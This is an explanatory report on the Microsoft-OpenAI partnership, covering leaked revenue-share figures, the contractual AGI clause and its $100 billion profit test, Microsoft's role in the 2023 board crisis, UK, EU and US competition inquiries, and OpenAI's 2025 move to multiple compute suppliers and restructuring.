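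In November 2025 the technology blogger Ed Zitron published figures from leaked documents in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* shows that Microsoft received $493.8 million from OpenAI in 2024 and $865.9 million in the first nine months of 2025. About $411 million of the 2025 amount came between July and September, almost as much as in the first half of the year.

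Zitron noted that if $493.8 million was 20% of OpenAI's revenue, then its 2024 revenue was about $2.5 billion, but the press had reported $3.7 billion. For the first half of 2025, the same calculation gave $2.3 billion, compared with the $4.3 billion reported. This concerned him because it suggested that OpenAI's sales were much lower than people believed.

There is a more ordinary explanation. The payments ran in both directions, and the leaked figures show what Microsoft received after subtracting what it owed OpenAI on sales from Azure and from its search engine, Bing, according to The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, which cites TechCrunch. The sums work out roughly as follows:

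| | 2024 | January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported revenue | $3.7 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 20% owed to Microsoft | $740 million | $860 million |
| Net payment in the leaked documents | $494 million | $455 million |
| Difference, owed by Microsoft to OpenAI | $246 million | $405 million |
| Microsoft sales that this implies | $1.2 billion | $2.0 billion |

The last two rows are estimates that assume both rates were exactly 20% and the reported revenue did not already include Microsoft's payments. Neither company has confirmed the leaked figures. But the implied sales are plausible, and this reading avoids assuming that OpenAI's revenue was overstated by billions of dollars.

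The leaked payment figures total about $1.36 billion over 21 months, roughly a tenth of what Microsoft had invested. Microsoft received this while OpenAI was losing money and had no profits to distribute.

### What the AGI clause said

All of these licences excluded AGI, as the phrase "pre-AGI technologies" had implied in 2019. The 36-page contract from 2019 became public as a trial exhibit in 2026. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, a definition taken almost word for word from OpenAI's charter.

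In 2023 OpenAI said publicly that, under the clause, its nonprofit's board would decide when the company had attained AGI. The AGI system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. Microsoft had no seat on the board.

OpenAI's wording excludes the AGI system from Microsoft's licences but leaves the licences to earlier technology in place. If the board had declared a successor to GPT-4 to be AGI, Microsoft could have kept selling GPT-4 but could not have put the successor into Office or offered it on Azure. This would still have hurt Microsoft badly, because few customers would pay much for GPT-4 once OpenAI was selling something better. Some accounts go further than OpenAI's wording and make the loss sound total. For example, Willison (2026) writes in *Tracking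 the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that AGI would have made Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void".

The contract, which ran until 2030, restricted Microsoft from developing AGI on its own, according to *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025).

Two reports say instead that Microsoft did have rights to AGI. Luciano-Adams reports that Molo told the court the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* repeats a claim, from a single source of The Information, that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Both are probably wrong about the 2023 contract. Musk's own lawyers said in their filing that the licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI said the same at the time.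 Jin also reports that in June 2025 Microsoft was trying to have the clause removed or to secure exclusive access after AGI, which it would have had no reason to do if it already had those rights.

### The $100 billion test

The 2023 contract added a financial condition for AGI. The Information reported this in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. As Willison quotes the report, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to the documents.

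The $100 billion in this test was a total, and the quoted wording requires only that OpenAI's systems have the ability to generate it. OpenAI could in principle have met the test before earning the money, by showing that it was going to. People often misreport this. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed that the test meant $100 billion a year and called it "patently ludicrous", while heise online's *General artificial intelligence* says that a model would count as AGI once it had generated $100 billion.

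The profit caps help explain the test. Microsoft's own target of $92 billion would account for most of the $100 billion. A system that could earn $100 billion could pay the early investors everything they were entitled to, after which they would have no further claim on OpenAI's profits. Matt Levine, a financial columnist whom Willison quotes, had imagined this outcome in 2023, with OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to working for humanity. The profit test would have held OpenAI to that order, because it could not take AGI away from Microsoft until it was able to pay Microsoft its full capped return.

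The caps were set to rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the contract tied the AGI test to the caps themselves, and $100 billion was only their value in 2023, the threshold for AGI would have risen at the same rate. OpenAI's technology would then have had to improve quickly to avoid falling further short of the contract's definition of AGI.

### Could the clause have worked?

The clause was supposed to stop a single company from exploiting or misusing AGI for profit, according to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The news site heise online cites a similar account from the New York Times, which had spoken to 19 anonymous sources. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money to build AGI, but its charter promised AGI to everyone, so the clause was an attempt to take the money without handing over AGI to Microsoft.

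Jin reports that some Microsoft executives thought in 2019 that the AGI clause was arbitrary and unenforceable. Nadella accepted it anyway because Microsoft was far behind in AI.

The executives had a point about the definition. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argues that it was neither concrete nor easy to observe. Many jobs are hard to value economically. It is also unclear whether anyone could test a system on most jobs without first deploying it, and companies may hold back from using a capable system for legal or ethical reasons. Two honest experts could disagree about the same model, and a court would have had no obvious way to choose between them.

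The vague definition of AGI mattered more because OpenAI's board, which would apply it, was not neutral. Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from its most restrictive contract just as its technology became most valuable. OpenAI could then have kept the new system to itself or licensed it to Google or Amazon. Even without a declaration, the threat of one gave OpenAI leverage in negotiations, as *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* points out.

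The usual defence of this arrangement, that the board belonged to a nonprofit and had a duty to humanity rather than to shareholders, is only partly convincing. The nonprofit itself would have gained if OpenAI had escaped Microsoft's licence, and not all the directors were free of personal interest. Sutskever was one of the six directors in 2023, and messages quoted by Heath indicate that he then held about $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares. It is unclear whether such a stake would have given him a reason to end the licence or to keep it. Ending it might have made OpenAI more valuable, but *Non-profit motives* says that AGI itself was not meant to produce a financial return.

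In practice, OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft did more to restrain the board from declaring AGI than its directors' sense of duty did. In 2023 OpenAI bought all its computing from Azure and was counting on Microsoft for money. If the board had declared AGI on weak evidence, Microsoft could have sued, and OpenAI would have been in court against the company that ran its models. A threat to declare AGI would become more credible as OpenAI found other suppliers and investors. The board's freedom to act therefore depended on OpenAI's bargaining position at the time and hardly at all on what its systems could do, which is odd for a safety measure.

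The profit test protected Microsoft by limiting the board's discretion. Thurrott thought the clause strongly favoured Microsoft because OpenAI was so far from making money. The dates support this view, since OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder, and the contract ended in 2030. OpenAI could have argued earlier that its systems were able to earn $100 billion, but that would have been difficult while the company was losing money.

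The test also undermined the clause's purpose. If OpenAI had built a system that could do most human work but was too dangerous to release, the system would have earned nothing, and Microsoft could have argued that it was not AGI and that the licence still covered it. The clause was meant to keep this kind of system out of commercial hands. A very popular chatbot could also have passed the financial part of the test without being especially dangerous.

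Each version of the clause therefore failed for a different reason. The version without the profit test let OpenAI decide whether it had reached AGI under a definition that nobody could check. Adding the test made Microsoft's money safer, but the clause then no longer reliably covered the systems that had justified it. The October 2025 agreement addressed the first problem by having an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI's board never declared AGI, and the companies dropped the AGI condition in April 2026, when they also capped OpenAI's total revenue-share payments.

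## How much control Microsoft had: the 2023 board crisis and the competition inquiries

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not consult Microsoft, which by then had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied all of its computing. GeekWire reports that Murati, the board's choice as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Scott wrote to colleagues that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck". OpenAI published the news as soon as the board had told Altman.

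Microsoft could not stop the dismissal. Its veto over "Major Decisions" applied to matters such as mergers and restructuring, but the nonprofit's board chose the chief executive, and Microsoft had no vote on that board. It had never used its right to appoint a director, and the 2023 contract dropped that right. These details come from the UK Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) ruling on the partnership, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Hoffman had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, but he left OpenAI's in March 2023.

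### The offer to hire OpenAI's staff

Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary that OpenAI's staff could join. On Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". At 8:25 that evening, about 32 hours after Altman's dismissal, Nadella forwarded a message from Smith, who wrote that Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and could register it as soon as the state office opened on Monday.

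On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Altman would lead a new research lab at Microsoft. The next day a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a public petition threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On Tuesday morning Scott confirmed that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join.

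Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, including matching their pay and the OpenAI shares they had not yet earned. This was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Nadella later testified that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that it would have been worse if they had all gone to Microsoft's competitors.

The offer was credible because Microsoft already had the machines and a broad licence to OpenAI's technology. In an interview published that week, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights to continue the work alone: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The claim about people was the weakest, because without OpenAI's researchers Microsoft would probably have faced the same shortage of experience that Scott described in 2019.

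OpenAI announced Altman's return on Tuesday evening. The CMA later concluded that Microsoft had been an "influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. It found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the petition and that Microsoft had barely spoken to the directors. This is fair, although Microsoft's offer gave the petition much of its force. Without that offer, the staff would have been threatening to give up their jobs and unvested shares with no certainty of replacing either.

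### Microsoft's views on the new directors

Altman's return also depended on agreeing on a new board. On 21 November he texted with Nadella, Scott and Smith about candidates. The candidates' names became public at the 2026 trial, and GeekWire published them.

Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive and investor, but dropped the idea after Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon, where Gordon had been a director for 14 years. Nadella testified that he objected to both Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. The three Microsoft executives suggested or praised about a dozen other people. Nadella's suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation.

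By evening Altman was proposing a board of three: Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, a member of the old board. Smith thought Summers was "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky. Altman said he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored those views. The messages show that Microsoft's influence was weaker than a veto, although before he testified, GeekWire had described the exchange as close to a "shadow veto". Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection. None of the people GeekWire lists as Microsoft's suggestions was on the first new board, though one of them, Desmond-Hellmann, joined later. The CMA also found that Microsoft's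 role was "not decisive" and that the board had consulted it only through Altman.

But Nadella's objections to Greene and Gordon protected Microsoft without any clear benefit to the nonprofit. OpenAI depended on a single cloud supplier, so a director who knew Google's or Amazon's cloud business well could have been useful. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in AI safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem. He had called the old board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city", and he wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

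### The observer seat

On 20 November, Nadella called for changes to OpenAI's governance, saying "Surprises are bad." Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*, noted that Nadella left it unclear whether Microsoft would seek seats on the board. In December, Microsoft obtained the right to appoint an observer who could attend board meetings but not vote, which made it more likely to hear about the next crisis in advance.

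Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. Bass (2024), in *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*, linked the decision to scrutiny by competition authorities. The timing fits, since the UK, the EU and the US were all examining the partnership. Less than two weeks before Microsoft gave up the seat, the EU's competition commissioner had named it as one of her reasons for looking into the partnership.

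The seat was also of little value to Microsoft by then. According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings to keep its partners informed. Microsoft could therefore give up the seat, an obvious sign of influence, and still get most of the information. The CMA later cited the loss of the seat as evidence that Microsoft's influence had limits.

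### Material influence and control

The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December 2023, three weeks after the dismissal, because Microsoft's part in Altman's return suggested that it might have gained more control over OpenAI. UK merger law covers more than outright takeovers. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, one company can acquire three levels of control over another:

- Material influence: the ability to affect the other company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals.
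- De facto control: the ability to determine that policy in practice, without a controlling interest.
- Legal control: a controlling interest in the company, usually through a majority of the votes.

"Policy" means how a company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial aims. A move from one level of control to the next can count as a new merger, even if no shares change hands.

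In August 2023, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a product aimed at businesses that were already Microsoft's customers. The launch illustrates the difference between the first two levels. A partner with material influence could have objected, and OpenAI might have changed its plans to avoid a dispute, while a partner with de facto control could have blocked the launch.

The CMA could not act on material influence alone, because Microsoft had acquired it too long ago. The authority normally has four months to act after a merger takes place or the important facts become public. Microsoft acknowledged during the investigation that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA had not investigated then because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note on the new $10 billion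 contract, and the CMA decided that Microsoft's level of influence had not changed.

By the end of 2023, the CMA could intervene only if Microsoft's influence had increased to de facto control. It worried that Microsoft could use such control to withhold OpenAI's models from rival cloud providers and software companies, but it would consider harm to competition only after finding a change of control.

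### What the CMA found

OpenAI changed its account during the investigation. At first it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. In September 2024 it made a new submission about Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs", with examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. The CMA left the names of the inputs out of its published decision. OpenAI had a reason to play down its dependence on Microsoft at first, but by September 2024 it wanted new terms from Microsoft and so had a reason to stress it.

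The companies' internal documents are better evidence, and the CMA used them to examine three possible sources of control.

Microsoft's formal rights were mostly ordinary investor protections, but the CMA found that it had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over the company's commercial policy. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft's money in October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion, including more than $1 billion from Thrive Capital. Microsoft reportedly contributed $750 million, about 11% of the total.

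Microsoft had more control through computing. The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI because it controlled OpenAI's supply of computing power. The arrangement had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

The licence also limited OpenAI's choice of partners, because some deals required Microsoft's consent. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its product on OpenAI's API instead. Apple asked OpenAI in the same period about adding ChatGPT features to its devices, and Microsoft eventually seemed content with that deal. The CMA redacted so much of this part of its decision that readers cannot tell whether Microsoft blocked the first deal or OpenAI dropped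 it.

On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. OpenAI had found new investors, made deals with other companies and obtained changes to its computing supply, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. There had been no change of control, so the CMA had no power to review the partnership.

Six weeks before the CMA's decision, Microsoft had given up part of its compute exclusivity, and the CMA relied particularly on that change. It ruled on the partnership "in its current form" and did not say what it would have decided a year earlier, when OpenAI still had to buy all its computing from Microsoft.

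Some critics suspected political pressure. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* notes that the decision came one day after the CMA launched its merger inquiry. It quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who said that big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. The one-day gap proves little, because the launch was a formality after 15 months of work. Political pressure is harder to test for, but the European Commission had reached the same conclusion about control eight months earlier.

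Joel Bamford, who signed the decision, warned that it addressed only whether the CMA had jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

### The European and American inquiries

The European Commission had a simpler test under the EU Merger Regulation. It had to establish whether Microsoft had acquired control of OpenAI "on a lasting basis". Neither material influence nor a few days of intense pressure in November 2023 would have been enough.

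The European Commission announced in January 2024 that it was considering whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. On 28 June, Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said in a speech that the Commission had looked at the January 2023 investment, Altman's dismissal and return, and Microsoft's observer seat, and had found no lasting control (republished by IEU Monitoring, 2024). She did not explain the reasoning further, so her conclusion carries less weight than the CMA's detailed decision.

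ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal* explains that the Commission was also examining the partnership under the EU's antitrust rules, which target abuse by dominant companies. It was requesting more information about whether "certain exclusivity clauses" could harm competitors. This was a better question than whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, because API exclusivity could keep OpenAI's models off Amazon's cloud either way.

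The Commission did not regard such partnerships as harmful in themselves. In *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, a policy brief by Commission staff, Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori (2024) wrote that they could help small developers obtain computing power and reach customers, but could also make those developers dependent and shut out competitors.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the partnership without applying a merger test. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic, an AI developer in which Amazon and Google had invested. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff published their report a year later and said they had not assessed whether anyone had acted illegally.

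The FTC staff highlighted "circular spending", in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer that must spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. This reduces the investor's risk. One cloud company wrote that it could rent the machines to other customers or use them itself if its partner failed. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that much of Microsoft's support for OpenAI came as Azure credits, although Brockman had described the first $1 billion as cash.

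The staff also warned that developers could become locked in to one cloud, because their contracts might prevent them from leaving and moving would take time even if it were allowed. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and a change to its public code in December 2020 was still labeled "move to azure". The staff took this as a sign that the move was unfinished after 17 months. A single label is weak evidence that the move was unfinished, but the contractual lock-in is not in doubt.

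Much of the report's most revealing material cannot be tied to Microsoft because the staff concealed which company had written what. For example, one contract effectively stopped a developer from releasing a model through its own API before the model was available on its partner's cloud. This term could have come from any of the three partnerships.

FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2025) told readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and the staff had said that measuring the effect on competition was beyond the study's scope. The report is therefore more useful as a description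 of the contracts than as evidence of harm. The FTC had separately opened a broad antitrust investigation into Microsoft in November 2024 that included the company's AI investments.

### Was exclusivity a form of control?

Musk's lawyers argued at the 2026 trial that Microsoft's share of the capital and its approval rights amounted to control of OpenAI. Microsoft had told the CMA that it did not gain control through its investments, contractual rights or supply of computing power.

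Several facts support Microsoft's position. Companies often agree to buy from one supplier in return for funding or a discount, and investors that take large risks commonly receive exclusive licences. OpenAI still decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. It competed with Microsoft for business customers, and in May 2024 it added ChatGPT features that worked with Google Drive as well as Microsoft's storage service.

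Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing and was also its largest investor, main licensee and direct competitor, a rare combination for a supplier. These roles reinforced one another. If OpenAI ran short of computing, exclusivity stopped it from buying more from Amazon. It needed Microsoft's approval to adopt a new structure that would attract other investors. If its staff walked out, Microsoft could hire them and keep using the technology they had built.

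Microsoft's powers over OpenAI were mostly powers to refuse, delay or compete. They made it harder for OpenAI to act against Microsoft's wishes, but they did not let Microsoft choose OpenAI's models, products or chief executive. The CMA's description, a high degree of material influence, fits the evidence better than either side's account. OpenAI also remained independent enough to bargain over the contracts that restricted it, and in January 2025 it obtained the first change to Microsoft's compute exclusivity.

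## The end of exclusive computing supply and the dispute over restructuring, January to September 2025

OpenAI had been short of computing since ChatGPT's first weeks, when it turned away 50 million people. In October 2024 Altman complained on Reddit that a lack of processing power had delayed the company's products, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. He was in effect complaining about Azure, because OpenAI could buy computing only from Microsoft at the time.

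OpenAI later gave a second reason for wanting more suppliers. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company had once "relied on a single compute provider" and that using several gave it resilience and "compute certainty", GeekWire reports. With one supplier, any delay in building Azure's data centres delayed OpenAI too. OpenAI also published a chart showing that its revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025 as its computing capacity grew. The chart does not show which caused the other, since added capacity let OpenAI serve more customers, and having more customers would also lead it to buy more capacity.

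Microsoft said that computing was scarce and that OpenAI was already getting a great deal of it. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken machines away from its own AI teams to supply the partnership. Microsoft was also renting capacity from CoreWeave, a much smaller cloud company that specialises in GPUs. About two-thirds of CoreWeave's $1.92 billion in revenue in 2024 came from Microsoft, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave inks $11.9 billion contract with OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2025). Microsoft is unlikely to have spent that much, roughly $1.3 billion, with a competitor if it could have built enough data centres itself.

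The two accounts are compatible. Google also told analysts in April 2025 that it could not meet all its cloud customers' demand, so OpenAI would probably have run short of computing capacity with any single supplier.

### From exclusivity to first refusal

On 21 January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had given up part of its compute exclusivity and now had a right of first refusal on new capacity. It had also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity of its own, "primarily for research and training of models". At the same time, possibly in return, OpenAI made a "new, large Azure commitment", the size of which Microsoft did not disclose.

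OpenAI could now go to a rival if Microsoft could not meet its needs, as Fortune (2025) explained. Suppose OpenAI wanted a new data centre with 100,000 GPUs, ready in a year:

1. OpenAI would take the order to Microsoft first, even if it preferred another supplier.
2. If Microsoft accepted, it would provide the machines through Azure and collect the rent. OpenAI could not move the order elsewhere.
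3. If Microsoft declined or could not deliver, OpenAI could place the order with a company such as Oracle, which would collect the rent instead.

Under the old contract, when Azure had no spare capacity, OpenAI had to wait or persuade Microsoft to let it use another provider.

OpenAI's freedom under this arrangement depended on details that Microsoft did not disclose, such as how long Microsoft had to answer and whether it had to match a rival's price and delivery date. Microsoft could have held up a project almost as effectively as before if it had six months to reply, but could have taken only the orders it was ready to fill if it had two weeks. The right could also deter rivals, since Oracle might spend months designing a data centre for OpenAI and then lose the order to Microsoft. Rivals still took that risk in 2025, and Microsoft gave up the right that October (Microsoft, 2025).

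The January change covered only computing. Microsoft kept the following rights until 2030:

- Its licence to OpenAI's technology, which covered both the models and the infrastructure behind them, for use in products such as its Copilot assistant.
- API exclusivity.
- The revenue share, in both directions.

OpenAI could therefore train a model in an Oracle data centre, but it had to run the model on Azure to sell it through the API. Amazon customers could not buy the model from Amazon until April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). If the model attracted new ChatGPT subscribers, Microsoft would receive 20% of what they paid, even though it had supplied none of the machines used for training.

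This was a good trade for Microsoft. It gave up exclusivity, which obliged it to supply a customer whose demand was growing faster than it could build data centres, and kept rights that required much less spending. OpenAI gained the freedom it needed most urgently, to buy computing from other suppliers, though it had to ask Microsoft's permission each time.

### The supply deals of 2025

OpenAI announced Stargate, the largest of its new projects, on the same day. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes it as a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, with $100 billion to be spent "immediately". The first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and the investment firm MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. Microsoft was a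 technology partner but was not listed among the first shareholders.

Stargate and the agreements that followed by the end of September differ greatly in how firm they were:

| Date in 2025 | Supplier or partner | Size | Purpose | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Stargate | $500 billion over four years | New US data centres | Plan, with agreements still unfinished |
| 10 March | CoreWeave | Up to $11.9 billion | Training models and running services | Contract |
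| May | CoreWeave | Up to $4 billion | More cloud capacity | Contract |
| May | Google Cloud | Not disclosed | Training and running models | Contract, according to unnamed sources |
| 22 July | Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts, later put at more than $300 billion over five years | New Stargate data centres | Agreement, with most of the capacity unbuilt |
| 23 September | SoftBank | Up to 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months | Two Stargate sites | Plan, with construction begun at one site |
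| 25 September | CoreWeave | Up to $6.5 billion | Training the next models | Contract |

The rows overlap and cannot be added together. OpenAI counted the Oracle agreement and its continuing projects with CoreWeave as parts of Stargate.

The CoreWeave contracts were the firmest. CoreWeave (2025) announced the first in March, and Bloomberg's *Cloud Provider CoreWeave Inks $11.9 Billion Contract With OpenAI* (2025) reported that it would run for five years. If OpenAI used the full $11.9 billion, it would pay an average of $2.4 billion a year, more than CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. OpenAI also received $350 million of CoreWeave's stock. This made OpenAI an investor in its supplier, the reverse of its arrangement with Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI while supplying it. OpenAI would gain if CoreWeave's shares rose, and the contract, announced just before CoreWeave's stock market listing,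 was likely to help them rise.

In May, Ludlow (2025) reported the second contract in *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal*. After the third, CoreWeave (2025) put the total at about $22.4 billion. Each figure was an "up to" maximum, so OpenAI could end up paying less.

Nobody gave a dollar figure for the Google deal, but it is the best evidence that the January amendment mattered. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI taps Google in unprecedented cloud deal despite AI rivalry, sources say* (2025), Google and OpenAI had discussed an arrangement for months, and a source said OpenAI's "lock-in" with Microsoft had previously blocked it. Google and OpenAI completed the deal in May, four months after the lock-in ended. All three companies declined to comment, so the account depends on anonymous sources.

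Selling computing capacity to OpenAI was an odd choice for Google, because ChatGPT was the biggest threat to its search business in years and Google was short of machines for its existing customers. Analysts at Scotiabank still called the deal a big win for Google's cloud business. OpenAI's willingness to buy from one of its main competitors suggests that it badly needed capacity.

### How much of Stargate was real

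The Oracle agreement was by far the largest, at 4.5 gigawatts. The companies measured it in gigawatts, a unit of power, because electricity supply limits how many chips a data centre can run. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) says that this capacity, together with a site already under construction in Abilene, Texas, would bring Stargate to more than 5 gigawatts and over 2 million chips. That many chips is more than 400 times the 5,000 GPUs Sutskever had wanted eight years earlier.

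Sources differ on how much OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* cites a Wall Street Journal report of $30 billion a year. In September, OpenAI (2025) put the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years, an average of more than $60 billion a year. The payments may have been set to start low and rise as new sites opened, or the larger figure may have included more than rent. OpenAI's own statement is the better evidence for the total. Either figure was far more than OpenAI could afford at the time, since its sales were running at $10 billion a year in June 2025.

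OpenAI's statements about Stargate became firmer faster than the project progressed. In January, OpenAI said the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion. By July it was calling this a "commitment" to build 10 gigawatts, and in September it said it expected to secure the full commitment, meaning find the sites and partners, by the end of the year. The five new sites announced in September brought planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts, with more than $400 billion of investment over three years, but only Abilene was operating. Oracle had begun delivering Nvidia's latest machines there in June, and OpenAI was using them for early training runs and for running models.

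Abilene would reach 1.2 gigawatts when finished in 2026, about a sixth of the planned total. On the day of the Oracle announcement, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Oracle to develop 4.5 more gigawatts of data center* (2025) noted reports that Stargate was scaling back its near-term plans, although OpenAI said it now expected to exceed the original target.

OpenAI still depended on Azure in 2025. It said in January that its use of Azure would keep growing, and in July that Microsoft would continue to provide cloud services, including through Stargate. But OpenAI now had other suppliers that wanted its business and were planning around it. To pay them, it needed money from investors, the largest of which wanted OpenAI to restructure first.

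### Why OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI had announced that it would unwind the capped-profit structure, a project it called "Watershed" internally. The structure had made it harder to raise money, because OpenAI was asking new investors for tens of billions of dollars in exchange for limited returns, and it had no ordinary shares to sell on a stock exchange.

On 31 March 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI and planned to pass $10 billion of that to other investors, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). *Advising Visionaries on the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a case study by SoftBank's law firm, Morrison Foerster, explains that OpenAI could not issue preferred stock, the usual security in such deals, which gives holders priority over ordinary shareholders. The lawyers instead had to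 write a special instrument called a convertible interest right.

SoftBank also made the size of the investment round depend on OpenAI completing a recapitalisation, the exchange of its capped-profit interests for ordinary shares, by the end of 2025. SoftBank paid $7.5 billion in April, before the recapitalisation, and the other $22.5 billion, three-quarters of its own investment, only in December, after OpenAI had met the condition. GeekWire's statement that "the funding could not proceed" without the recapitalisation is therefore slightly too strong.

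Microsoft could use its veto over "Major Decisions", obtained with its first $1 billion investment, to block the OpenAI restructuring on which $22.5 billion from another investor depended. Wetter, Microsoft's corporate development executive, confirmed in a deposition that the veto covered turning the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

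Musk also challenged the restructuring. He asked the federal court hearing his lawsuit to intervene, arguing that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not approved the plan and might never do so. The court denied his motion, according to a later filing by OpenAI (2026). The plan changed during the year, and in September 2025 OpenAI disclosed what the same filing calls "a substantially different form of recapitalization".

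### The quarrels of June 2025

The talks with Microsoft went badly. On 16 June the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. The companies disagreed on several issues, and the hardest was how much of the new company Microsoft would own.

Siegler's *OpenAI and Microsoft Risk Open War* quotes a Journal report that Microsoft was asking for more than OpenAI would give. The same day, The Information reported that OpenAI wanted Microsoft to give up its rights to future profits in return for about 33% of the shares, according to Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025). The Information's source was someone who had spoken to OpenAI's executives.

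A third of the shares would give Microsoft a smaller percentage of profits than the 49% it was due after recovering its investment, but with no limit on the total. The 49% payments would stop at the target redemption amount, originally $92 billion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $150 billion in profits, Microsoft would receive more under the old arrangement. If it paid out $1 trillion, Microsoft would receive $92 billion under the old arrangement and $330 billion with a third of the shares. Microsoft would receive the same amount either way if OpenAI paid out about $280 billion, ignoring the 20% annual increases in the target, which would raise that figure the longer OpenAI took to pay.

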